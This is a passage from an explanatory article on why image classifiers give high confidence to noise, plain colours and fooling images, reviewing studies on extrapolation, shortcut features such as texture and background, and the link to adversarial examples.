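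They tested this on random noise multiplied by 10,000. For ordinary networks trained on five small-image datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of normal test images also accepted between 99.4% and 100% of the scaled noise. With an ordinary extra class, results varied widely between training runs, while the squared version rejected all the scaled noise on every dataset.

### Noise within the pixel range

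Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can display an image multiplied by 10,000. If values run from 0 to 1 and the brightest value in an image is 0.5, the largest possible factor is 2. With a gap of 0.5*a*, a factor of 2 gives a confidence of only 73%. A white image cannot be scaled up at all. The theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, because the regions where it guarantees high confidence may lie entirely outside the valid range.

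Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on valid noise images. They trained networks on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. To make the noise images, they shuffled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred them and stretched the contrast to the full range. They also tried to raise the confidence with a gradient search that could change each value by up to 0.3.

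| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, noise | Mean confidence, noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Without the search, the networks were less confident on noise than on normal images for every dataset, though sometimes not by much. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more confident on noise than on photographs of house numbers (80.0%), which contain none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The search raised average confidence to 100% on all four datasets, and the resulting images still did not visibly resemble the training data.

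In an experiment that followed the theorem more closely, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Even a network they had trained to have low confidence on noise eventually reached 99.9%, though the median factor on MNIST was about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

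They then brought the scaled images back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still had confidence above 95% in the normally trained networks, so high confidence does not require invalid pixel values. Some of these images were almost entirely white with scattered coloured specks, because at a factor of 28.1, about 96% of the values in uniform noise exceed 1. At the CIFAR-10 factor of 8.1, about 88% do.

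### One label for nearly every noise image

A classifier can also give many random noise images the same label. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) gave four ImageNet classifiers 1,000 unoptimised noise images whose mean and variance matched those of ImageNet photographs.

| Classifier | Most common label | Share of noise images | Second most common label |
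|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | Chain mail | 99.3% | Prayer rug, 0.3% |
| VGG16 | Doormat | 98.9% | Sandbar, 1.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Prayer rug | 93.6% | Chain mail, 6.0% |
| ResNet50 | Window screen | 78.8% | Jean, 13.7% |

In a smaller test, four CIFAR-10 classifiers labeled 100 noise images. Every label was "cat" or "bird", and two of the classifiers gave all 100 images the same label.

These figures count labels and don't measure confidence. If "chain mail" had a logit of 1 on every noise image and the other 999 classes had a logit of 0, the network would label every image chain mail with 0.27% confidence. If the chain mail logit were 20, the labels would be the same but the confidence would be over 99.99%.

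Noise images probably get the same label so often because a network's averaged features differ much less between them than their pixels do. Each image contains the same kind of random detail everywhere. If a channel has 784 positions with independent outputs, its spatial mean varies only 1/28 as much between noise images as a single output does. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the real reduction is smaller, but the logits may still change so little that the same class scores highest on almost every image, even if its lead is narrow.

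That explains why the label is stable, but not why it is chain mail or doormat. Menn and colleagues point out that the common ImageNet labels belong to objects with simple geometric patterns such as grids. They suggest that the network starts with these classes and keeps them if it detects no further information. For CIFAR-10, they suggest that the network assigns images it can't otherwise identify to the cat and bird classes because these animals appear in so many postures.

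The noise may instead activate units that detect mesh and woven cloth, in which case "chain mail" would be a response to texture and not a default. Testing the network on plain colours, which have no texture, could help to separate these explanations. The label should stay the same if the class is a default, but usually change if the network responds to texture.

### The drift towards a constant prediction

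*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. The class probabilities tend towards the best constant prediction, the one that would give the lowest average training penalty if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data. A network trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs would drift towards probabilities of 70% for cat and 30% for dog, and one trained on 1,000 equally common classes towards 0.1% for each.

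They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images but also of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included rotated digits, photographs with added noise or blur, and sketches and paintings of ImageNet objects. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant. In general, the easier a set was to distinguish, the closer the predictions were to the constant.

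Averaging predictions over many images could create a false impression of drift. If a network classifies half the images as cats and the other half as dogs, each with full confidence, its average prediction is an uncertain 50–50. Kang and colleagues avoided this in their main measurements by computing the distance for each image before averaging.

They traced the drift to the size of the features. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions in feature space, and the features of training images lie largely along those directions. The features of unfamiliar images lie more in other directions, so their weighted sums are smaller, and the effect builds up over the layers. The biases do not depend on the input, so their share of the output grows.

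Suppose a photograph produces a logit gap of 10 in a two-class network without biases, and thus a confidence of 99.995%. If each of three layers multiplies the size of a noise image's features, relative to the photograph's, by 0.3, only 2.7% of the gap remains. The confidence is then 57%, close to the 50% the network would give an all-zero input.

Kang and colleagues measured both parts of this mechanism in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rotating the digits further or adding more noise to the photographs made the weighted sums in the later layers smaller. When they replaced the features near the end of a network with zeros, so that only the remaining biases affected the output, the prediction was close to the best constant. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and other renditions. Their supporting proof covers only a simplified two-class network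 trained with infinitely small steps.

Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with their own uncertainty, and found that the predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs. The best constant for these networks includes a high uncertainty, so the rise suggests that outputs move towards the best constant rather than merely shrinking towards zero. A classifier with equally common classes can't distinguish the two explanations, because shrinking its outputs towards zero also moves them towards the best constant.

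The best constant output depends on the training task. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for declining to choose. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average reward of −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift toward the best constant declines to choose, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

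The drift toward a constant prediction has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues changed MNIST digits along the gradient to make a network mislabel them, the features grew larger in every layer and the predictions moved away from the constant. Following the gradient had probably aligned the features with the network's weights.

Unoptimised noise can do this too. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the faces were blurred, but away from it if they were covered in scattered extreme pixels. The noisier the face, the higher the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that the noise added a lot of this texture.

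### When confidence rises and when it falls

The drift can occur in a network where Hein and colleagues' theorem also holds. In the two-class example without biases, multiplying the noise image by *a* multiplies its logit gap by *a*. The gap is 0.27 at the original scale and 8.1 at 30 times that scale, where the confidence is 99.97%. Misalignment reduces the gap by a fixed factor, so a large enough input can make up for it. The pixel range may not allow an input that large.

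For valid images, alignment with the weights therefore affects confidence more than distance from the training data does. A search for high confidence creates this alignment, and it raised average confidence to 100% for all four of Hein and colleagues' networks even though each pixel value could change by at most 0.3. Noise or plain colour can have a similar effect without a search if it happens to contain a cue the network relies on. If an unfamiliar image contains no such cue, confidence is more likely to fall, but it may not fall far. The best constant prediction for CIFAR-10 would have a confidence of 10%, but Hein and colleagues' network averaged 82.5% on smoothed noise.

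Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes its statistics from the input being processed, so multiplying an image by 10,000 can't make the normalised features 10,000 times larger. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits of such a network stay bounded, so its confidence need not tend to 1. Batch normalisation gives no such protection because, after training, it doesn't compute its statistics from the input.

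Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. If a layer rescales 768 features to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their norm is about 27.7. When the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can be as large as 27.7 before biases. A lead of that size over every other class is far more than 99% confidence requires, even with 1,000 classes. Kang and colleagues also found that features of unfamiliar inputs shrank in much the same way with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, so the shrinkage does not seem to depend on normalisation.

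The image classifiers in all these experiments use designs from before 2025, and many newer networks replace the ReLU with smoother functions such as the GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for very positive ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network outside its training range and found that its error grew in both directions. Each GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, so this is expected if some units have positive weights on the input and others negative ones. The result suggests that a smoother activation function alone does not stop outputs from growing as inputs move far from the data, although the researchers did not measure confidence in an image classifier.

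## What these images show about shortcut features

Suppose a classifier labels a plain blue sheet "fish". It may have learned from its training photographs that blue is evidence of fish. Blue would then be a shortcut feature, and would also affect how the classifier labels real photographs. Or the label may be an accident of how its weights respond to an input far from anything in the training data, with no effect on how it labels photographs. Experiments have found many shortcuts in image classifiers, but the blue sheet's label is consistent with either explanation.

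### How a classifier gains from background colour

The training penalty depends only on the probability the classifier gives the right class, so any cue that separates the classes in the training photographs helps to lower it, whether that cue is a fish's fins or the water around it.

Imagine a training set with equal numbers of fish and birds. The background is blue in 95% of the fish photographs and 5% of the bird photographs, so "fish" is the right answer for 95% of blue backgrounds. The classifier can also detect whether the animal's outline looks more like a fish or a bird. Many of the animals are partly hidden, though, and the outline points to the right class only 90% of the time. If the two cues go wrong independently, the lowest penalty comes from a logit gap of

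$$z_{\text{fish}} - z_{\text{bird}} = 2.94\,c + 2.20\,s,$$

where *c* is 1 for a blue background and −1 for any other, and *s* is 1 for a fish-like outline and −1 for a bird-like one. The two weights are the natural logarithms of 0.95/0.05 and 0.90/0.10.

| Cues the classifier uses | Average penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% |
| Outline | 0.33 | 90% |
| Background colour | 0.20 | 95% |
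| Both | 0.12 | 95% |

Colour alone lowers the penalty more than the outline does. Adding the outline lowers it further but never changes a label, because the outline's 2.20 is smaller than colour's 2.94. A fish on a white plate has a gap of −0.74, so the classifier labels it a bird and gives "fish" a probability of only 32%. If half the photographs of each class had blue backgrounds, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50%, even though the outline would still indicate the correct class 90% of the time.

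A plain blue sheet has no outline, so *s* is 0 and the gap is 2.94, which gives "fish" a confidence of 95%. That would be a sensible answer for a photograph with a blue background and an animal too blurred to make out, but the sheet contains no animal.

The confidence would be higher still if the colour's contribution grew with the area it covers. If water fills 60% of a typical fish photograph, a sheet that is blue all over would then have a gap of 2.94/0.6 = 4.9 and a confidence of 99.3%, which is more than colour alone could justify for any photograph in the training set.

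### Texture instead of shape

ImageNet classifiers have relied heavily on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which texture and shape conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed the images to people and to four classifiers and counted how often the answer matched the shape or the texture, leaving out answers that matched neither.

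| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

One reason is that texture is nearly enough to do well on ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still ranked the right class in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The same kind of network, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, did so for only 10%.

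An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape over the texture in 81% of the conflicts, up from 22%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must come largely from the training data.

Texture is a less obvious shortcut than water behind a fish, because elephant skin is part of the elephant. It becomes a shortcut when conditions change. The four networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the outline but lose the texture. Because drawings also differ from photographs in other ways, the researchers relied mainly on the conflict images.

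A preference for texture helps explain why a pattern that fills the whole image can get a confident label. ResNet-50 gave a close-up of elephant skin an 81% probability of "Indian elephant", though no elephant's outline was visible. This preference does not explain labels for single-colour images, which have no texture.

These four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and the percentages may not hold for classifiers with other architectures or much larger training sets. Researchers still study convolutional networks' use of shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), for example, is about increasing it through the pooling layers.

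### Bird feeders and other background objects

Other shortcuts are objects that tend to appear alongside the class. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for them in the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 whose training had included photographs altered to mislead it. Optimised images from such "robust" networks are much easier for people to recognise.

A study of 232 ImageNet classes examined the five features that contributed most to each class's logit. For each feature, online workers saw five photographs that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs optimised to activate it more. The workers judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 features, most workers chose a separate object or the background, and 93 classes had at least one such feature. The sample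 included the classes with the highest and lowest accuracy, so these figures do not give a rate for ImageNet as a whole.

The optimised copies sometimes showed what a feature responded to when the photographs were ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the optimised copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. This supports Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's argument that optimisation can separate what causes a feature to activate from what merely appears alongside it, at least in a robust network.

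Singla and Feizi next added noise to the regions where these features were active and measured how often ordinary classifiers still gave the right label. For "drake", noise on any of the background features lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the duck's own features lowered it by less than 5%. Across all the classes, noise on the background features lowered the accuracy of each of the four classifiers they tested about as much as noise on the object did.

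That test shows that classifiers use the background, but not that the background can produce a label by itself. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, make this objection and call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features, in four steps:

1. They split each class's logit into components, each describing one way in which the penultimate features vary among that class's training photographs.
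2. Starting from plain grey, they optimised an image to raise one component, with a limit on the total change. For each class they kept the ten components whose images got the highest confidence.
3. A researcher looked for components whose optimised image and top training photographs showed something other than the object. This took about 13 hours, and after a second person's check 322 components in 233 classes remained.
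4. They collected real photographs that showed the cue without the object.

One image optimised for the class "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. Four ImageNet classifiers then gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no hummingbirds in them. Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder is fully visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%, so a cue can be harmful even if it is absent from most of a class's photographs.

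Two classes can also share a cue. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier whose training images showed them more often with one class may give that label to images of the other.

Most of these features carried over from the robust network to a wide range of other classifiers, including vision transformers. Neuhaus and colleagues also reduced the classifiers' reliance on these features without retraining, by removing a harmful component's contribution whenever it was positive. For example, if the feeder component adds 6 to a hummingbird logit of 11, the corrected logit is 5. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs barely changed, even for the strongest classifiers of the time. Those classifiers are now several years old, and the result doesn't show how common the same shortcuts are in newer ones.

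### Labels from a few scattered pixels

Classifiers can label an image confidently from some cues that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with a complete photograph and repeatedly replaced pixels with the average colour, choosing those whose loss least reduced the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, they stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 of 1,024. The table gives accuracies for ResNet20, a small residual network.

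| Pixels kept | Network trained on complete photographs | Network trained on the reduced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | – |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the chosen pixels were right 19.2% of the time. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 classifier needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of those pixels lay outside the object, showing the plate and table for "pizza", bamboo for "giant panda" and sky for "traffic light".

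Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns, because a new network trained on them could classify reduced versions of new photographs. But the pixels' positions could also explain that result. There are about 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so the positions can carry information. The first network's predicted class guided the search, so the second network may partly have inferred that prediction from the positions. If so, we would expect the two accuracies to match closely, as they do.

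The random pixels do not have this problem, since their positions do not depend on the picture. A network trained on them classified half the images correctly, five times the rate of guessing, so 51 scattered pixels contain useful information about the class. Colour probably supplies some of it. The researchers suggest that colour also helped the people, who could associate blue sky with aeroplanes, ships and birds.

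A second result suggests that the chosen pixels depend heavily on the network. One ResNet18 classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on them. If the pixels contained only cues that any network learns from the data, we would expect the two to agree more often. A picture that is 95% one colour is also very different from the training photographs, and the search selects for confidence, much as a search for fooling images does. The results for networks trained on complete photographs therefore reflect both learned shortcuts and accidental responses to images unlike the training data.

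Blanking a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing made the networks depend on more of the image. For ResNet20, it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.5 percentage points and raised accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and other damage by 6 points. These experiments covered only convolutional networks, so they do not show how few pixels current transformers need.

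### When the blank area becomes the cue

One way to test whether a classifier relies on the water behind a fish is to cover the water. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that the cover itself can change the label the classifier assigns. They divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out some of the squares, and ran ResNet-50 on the results.

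With half the squares black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with a quarter of the picture covered, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. ResNet-50 changed its label quickly even when the researchers covered the least important squares first, so hiding the object cannot explain most of the changes.

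Black squares scattered over a picture resemble a crossword, so the network seems to have treated the mask as evidence of one. Squares filled with the average ImageNet colour, a random colour or random pixels had much the same effect as black ones. Very large squares and blurring, which both introduce fewer sharp edges, had a smaller effect. A grid of dark squares is a good cue for a real crossword, but the network gave it too much weight in photographs of other things.

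ResNet-50's bias shrank when Jain and colleagues trained it on photographs with half the squares blacked out. Black squares then appeared with every class, so they no longer predicted any particular one. A vision transformer was less biased even without this training, particularly when the researchers deleted the tokens for the covered squares instead of blacking out the squares.

Transformers are affected too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a transformer, ViT-B16, to find tumours in brain scans. It labelled a complete scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

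They corrected this without changing the network, by training a small linear layer to turn the logits *z* for a masked scan into *Wz* + *b* and match the prediction for the complete scan. For example, if black patches always raised the "healthy" logit by 2, subtracting 2 would remove the bias. The size of the bias depends on how much of the scan the patches cover, and separate corrections for different amounts of coverage worked better than a single one. The success of such a simple correction suggests that the logits often still contain evidence of the tumour, and that the patches shift them in a fairly consistent direction.

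Anyone who tests a suspected shortcut by covering it needs a control, such as covering an equally large area that should not matter. Otherwise, if the cover itself changes the classifier's output, the change can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relies on the covered feature.

### Guessing the machine's label

If fooling images contain cues that the network learned from photographs, people might be able to see some of those cues too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) tested this with 48 patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet, and eight that look like television static. Each experiment had usable answers from about 160 to 190 people. In most versions, they guessed which label a machine had given an image.

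| Task | Options | People who did better than chance | Images with better-than-chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the set | 2 | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between AlexNet's first and second choices | 2 | 91% | 71% |
| Choose AlexNet's label from the whole set | 48 | 88% | 79% |
| Answer "What is this?" from the whole set | 48 | 90% | 81% |
| Find the static image that matches a label | 8 | 81% | 100% |

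In the first task, people chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. If they guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about half the images.

The limited options make the task much easier than it sounds. Someone who sees a golden, rounded blob only has to decide whether "bagel" fits better than "pinwheel", and the colour is enough for that. The second task is stricter because AlexNet's second choice for the blob was "pretzel", which is also golden and rounded. Agreement fell but did not disappear, so people must have used something more specific than the overall colour.

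Beating chance is also easy with 48 options, since a random guess is right only 2% of the time. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance, which is a more informative result. But people chose only from the labels of the images in the set, whereas AlexNet chose from 1,000.

Zhou and Firestone accept that people would probably struggle to name the objects without a list of labels. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog, which nobody takes for a real dog. A classifier cannot distinguish looking like an object from being one, because it has to output its best-matching label whether or not the object is there.

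People can use a short list of labels to work out what to look for, but the list cannot by itself make them agree with AlexNet. If the images contained nothing that people could connect with the labels, they would have chosen AlexNet's label half the time in the two-way tasks. Agreement above that rate is therefore good evidence of shared cues, though the cues may be weak, and this is hard to detect when people choose from a list. Asking people to name the images freely, or offering wrong labels for objects with matching colours and textures, would show how much they can recognise.

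Some of the shared cues belong to the object itself. The fooling image for "baseball" has diagonal red lines that resemble the stitching on a ball. The network responds to this sensible cue even without the rest of the baseball. This fits the results for elephant skin and makes it less likely that the network's response to such images is an accident of extrapolation. However, the fact that people can see the stitching does not show how much AlexNet relies on it in photographs.

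### From a blue sheet to reliance on blue

A unit's strong response to a blue sheet does not show that the classifier relies on blue to recognize fish in photographs. Even if that response makes the classifier label the sheet "fish", the unit may not respond to the blues in photographs, or its effect on the logits may cancel out there.

Two invented classifiers illustrate the problem. Let *q* be the background's blueness, measured as its blue value minus the average of its red and green values, and suppose that *q* is at most 0.6 in every training photograph. The first classifier has a fish–bird gap of 5*q*, and the second has a gap of 20 max(0, *q* − 0.75).

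| Background | Blueness *q* | Gap, first classifier | Gap, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazy water | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Deep blue water | 0.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Pure blue sheet | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both classifiers label the sheet "fish" with 99.3% confidence. Changing a photograph's background from hazy to deep blue raises the first classifier's probability for "fish" from 82% to 95%, but leaves the second's at 50%. The first has learned to use background color as a shortcut. The second contains a unit that outputs zero for every training photograph, so the penalty does not constrain that unit's weights, and the classifier's response to the sheet is an accidental result of how it extrapolates beyond those photographs.

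Changing the colour in photographs and measuring the change in the prediction would therefore help separate the two explanations. A good experiment would recolour only the background, keep its brightness and detail the same, stay within the range of colours in the training photographs, and include other colours as a control. If blue is a shortcut for "fish", blue backgrounds should raise the "fish" logit relative to competing logits more than green or brown ones do, even in photographs of birds. If the response to the sheet is an accident, the "fish" logit should hardly respond to blue in particular until the colour is more extreme than in any training photograph.

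De and Pedersen ran a fairly similar experiment in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They changed the colours of 49,101 ImageNet validation photographs and measured the accuracy of many classifiers. Three of their changes each kept one colour channel (red, green or blue) and set the other two to zero.

| Classifier | Original | No colour | Red only | Green only | Blue only |
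|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 32.6% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| ResNet | 78.3% | 67.4% | 43.3% | 44.4% | 18.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with extra unlabelled photographs | 86.8% | 80.9% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 63.2% |

Removing colour lowered the ResNet's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while turning everything blue lowered it by almost 60, so most of the larger drop came from something other than the loss of colour information. Most of the blue photographs were assigned to underwater classes such as "jellyfish" or to classes of night scenes. Giving the photographs a reddish tinge led to labels such as "meat market", "pomegranate" and "red wine". These are the errors we would expect from classifiers that treat colour as evidence of a class.

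The blue photographs differ from the originals in more than colour, though. Setting red and green to zero also discards detail and darkens the picture, which could explain the night scenes. The red and green versions lost two sets of values too but did less damage, so something about blue matters. That could be its darkness, since a pure blue picture looks darker than a pure red or green one. Every pixel was also more extreme than in most photographs, so part of the effect may again come from extrapolation.

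Newer networks did much better. The EfficientNet in the table still lost 24 percentage points on blue photographs, but that was less than half the ResNet's loss, and De and Pedersen found that larger networks were generally more robust. They did not test plain sheets, so their results do not show whether a network that depends more on colour in photographs also labels plain blue more confidently.

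Recolouring images can also show whether a unit inside a network responds to colour or shape. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. Two units in the penultimate layer responded most strongly to pink fives, so those images could not show whether either unit was detecting the colour or the digit.

The researchers then swapped the colours between digits. One unit still responded to the shape of the five, peaking at 71.3% of its previous level. The other responded to a different digit that now had the five's colour, peaking at 83.5% of its previous level. A pink sheet might well have activated this second unit, but the swap was needed to show that it had learned pink as a stand-in for "five". Measuring how often the predicted digit follows the colour would show how much the whole classifier depends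 on it.

Photographs of open water without fish offer a test that needs no editing, like the pictures of empty bird feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues collected. If the classifier labels them "fish", extrapolation is an unlikely explanation, because they are natural images with no artificial edges. But open water has waves and reflections as well as colour, and the test doesn't show which of these the classifier responds to. Recolouring can isolate the effect of colour, so the two tests are useful together.

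A single response can also combine a shortcut with an accident. In the fish and bird example, a blue background adds 2.94 to the logit gap in a photograph, but an all-blue sheet adds 4.9. Recolouring the photographs would reveal the 2.94, which is the part that affects how ordinary photographs are labelled. The other 1.96 arises because blue covers a larger area of the sheet than it did in the training photographs.

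## How these images relate to adversarial examples

The confident mistakes described so far occur on images that look nothing like photographs of the predicted class. Classifiers make equally confident mistakes on adversarial examples, which look to people just like the photographs they were made from. One explanation accounts for much of both kinds of mistake, but others that work well for adversarial examples do not explain the mistakes on an image of a single plain colour.

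### Close to one photograph or far from all of them

| | Adversarial example | Fooling image | Single-colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A photograph the classifier labels correctly | Usually noise, a plain image or a generated pattern | No photograph, just one colour |
| Distance from photographs | Very close to one | Far from all | Far from nearly all |
| What a person sees | The original object | Static or an abstract pattern | A plain colour |
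| The error | A wrong label | High confidence in any label | High confidence in any label, if it occurs |

An attacker usually changes each pixel value by at most *ε*, commonly 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A photograph that contains both pure black and pure white differs from any uniform grey image by at least 0.5 at some pixel, about 16 times that limit.

The two kinds of image also lead to different errors. If a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a cab "ambulance", it is wrong however confident it is, because the picture still shows a cab. No label is right for a blue sheet, so the best a classifier can do is give every label low confidence. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) treats fooling images as a separate category, but notes that "adversarial" has no precise definition.

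### Near-linear responses

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks misclassify both unnatural images and adversarial examples because they are too linear. In their account, many tiny pixel changes aligned with the weights add up to a large change in the output. Earlier researchers had attributed these errors to extreme nonlinearity and overfitting.

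If that is right, a single straight step should be enough to fool a network. Their fast gradient sign method takes one:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\right),$$

where *J* is the training penalty for the correct label. Every pixel value moves by exactly *ε*, in whichever direction raises the penalty. With *ε* = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A purely linear classifier mislabelled 99.9%, with a confidence of 79.3%. Digits remain easy to read after a change of this size.

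The researchers also started from an image of a 4, moved much further in the step's direction, and plotted the logits along the way. The plots were nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow stretch around the original image. Outside that stretch, the wrong labels were stable over long distances, and the logits became more extreme as the digit disappeared into meaningless patterns.

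An adversarial example and a fooling image can lie on the same line in input space. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a logit 5 higher than the wrong class, and each step of 0.1 along the line lowers this gap by 4. After two steps, the wrong class leads by 3 and has a confidence of 95%. After five steps, it leads by 15, and the image may no longer show anything recognisable.

Radial basis function networks, by contrast, respond more weakly to inputs farther from their training examples. A shallow one still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, these networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train had high error even on the training set.

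### Tests on rubbish-class inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would not assign to any of the classifier's classes. They generated some by drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
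|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per class, digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network, digits | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Finding a fooling image on these small datasets required no search. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that Nguyen and colleagues did not need evolutionary algorithms, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the regular patterns in the evolved images came from the search method. The exception is important because pixel-by-pixel evolution usually failed to reach high confidence on ImageNet.

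About half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors were "frog" and none were "airplane", so getting a particular label took slightly more work. When the researchers changed noise by one gradient step towards a chosen class, the network gave it that label with at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts on average. The rate was 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class.

The noise was also much larger in magnitude than real digits, with a norm of about 28 compared with roughly 9 for a typical digit. If the digit networks took pixel values from 0 to 1, as in the adversarial tests, about two thirds of the random values fell outside the valid range. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within that range, and their digit network had an average confidence of 46.3% on it. The comparison is rough because the networks and the noise differ, but the size of the inputs probably accounts for part of the 92.8%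 confidence. That would fit the linear explanation, in which outputs become more extreme as inputs grow.

### Patterns that predict the label

Near-linearity explains how small changes can have large effects, but not why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces these weights because the patterns help predict the label.

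They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. For example, every cat photograph in a collection could contain faint stripes with a strength of 0.01, and every dog photograph could contain the same stripes with light and dark reversed. The stripes would predict the class perfectly, but changing each pixel by 0.02 would turn one pattern into the other.

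To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. They picked a target class for each training photograph.
2. They changed the photograph slightly, until an ordinary classifier gave it the target label.
3. They relabelled the changed photograph with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on the changed photographs alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

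They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

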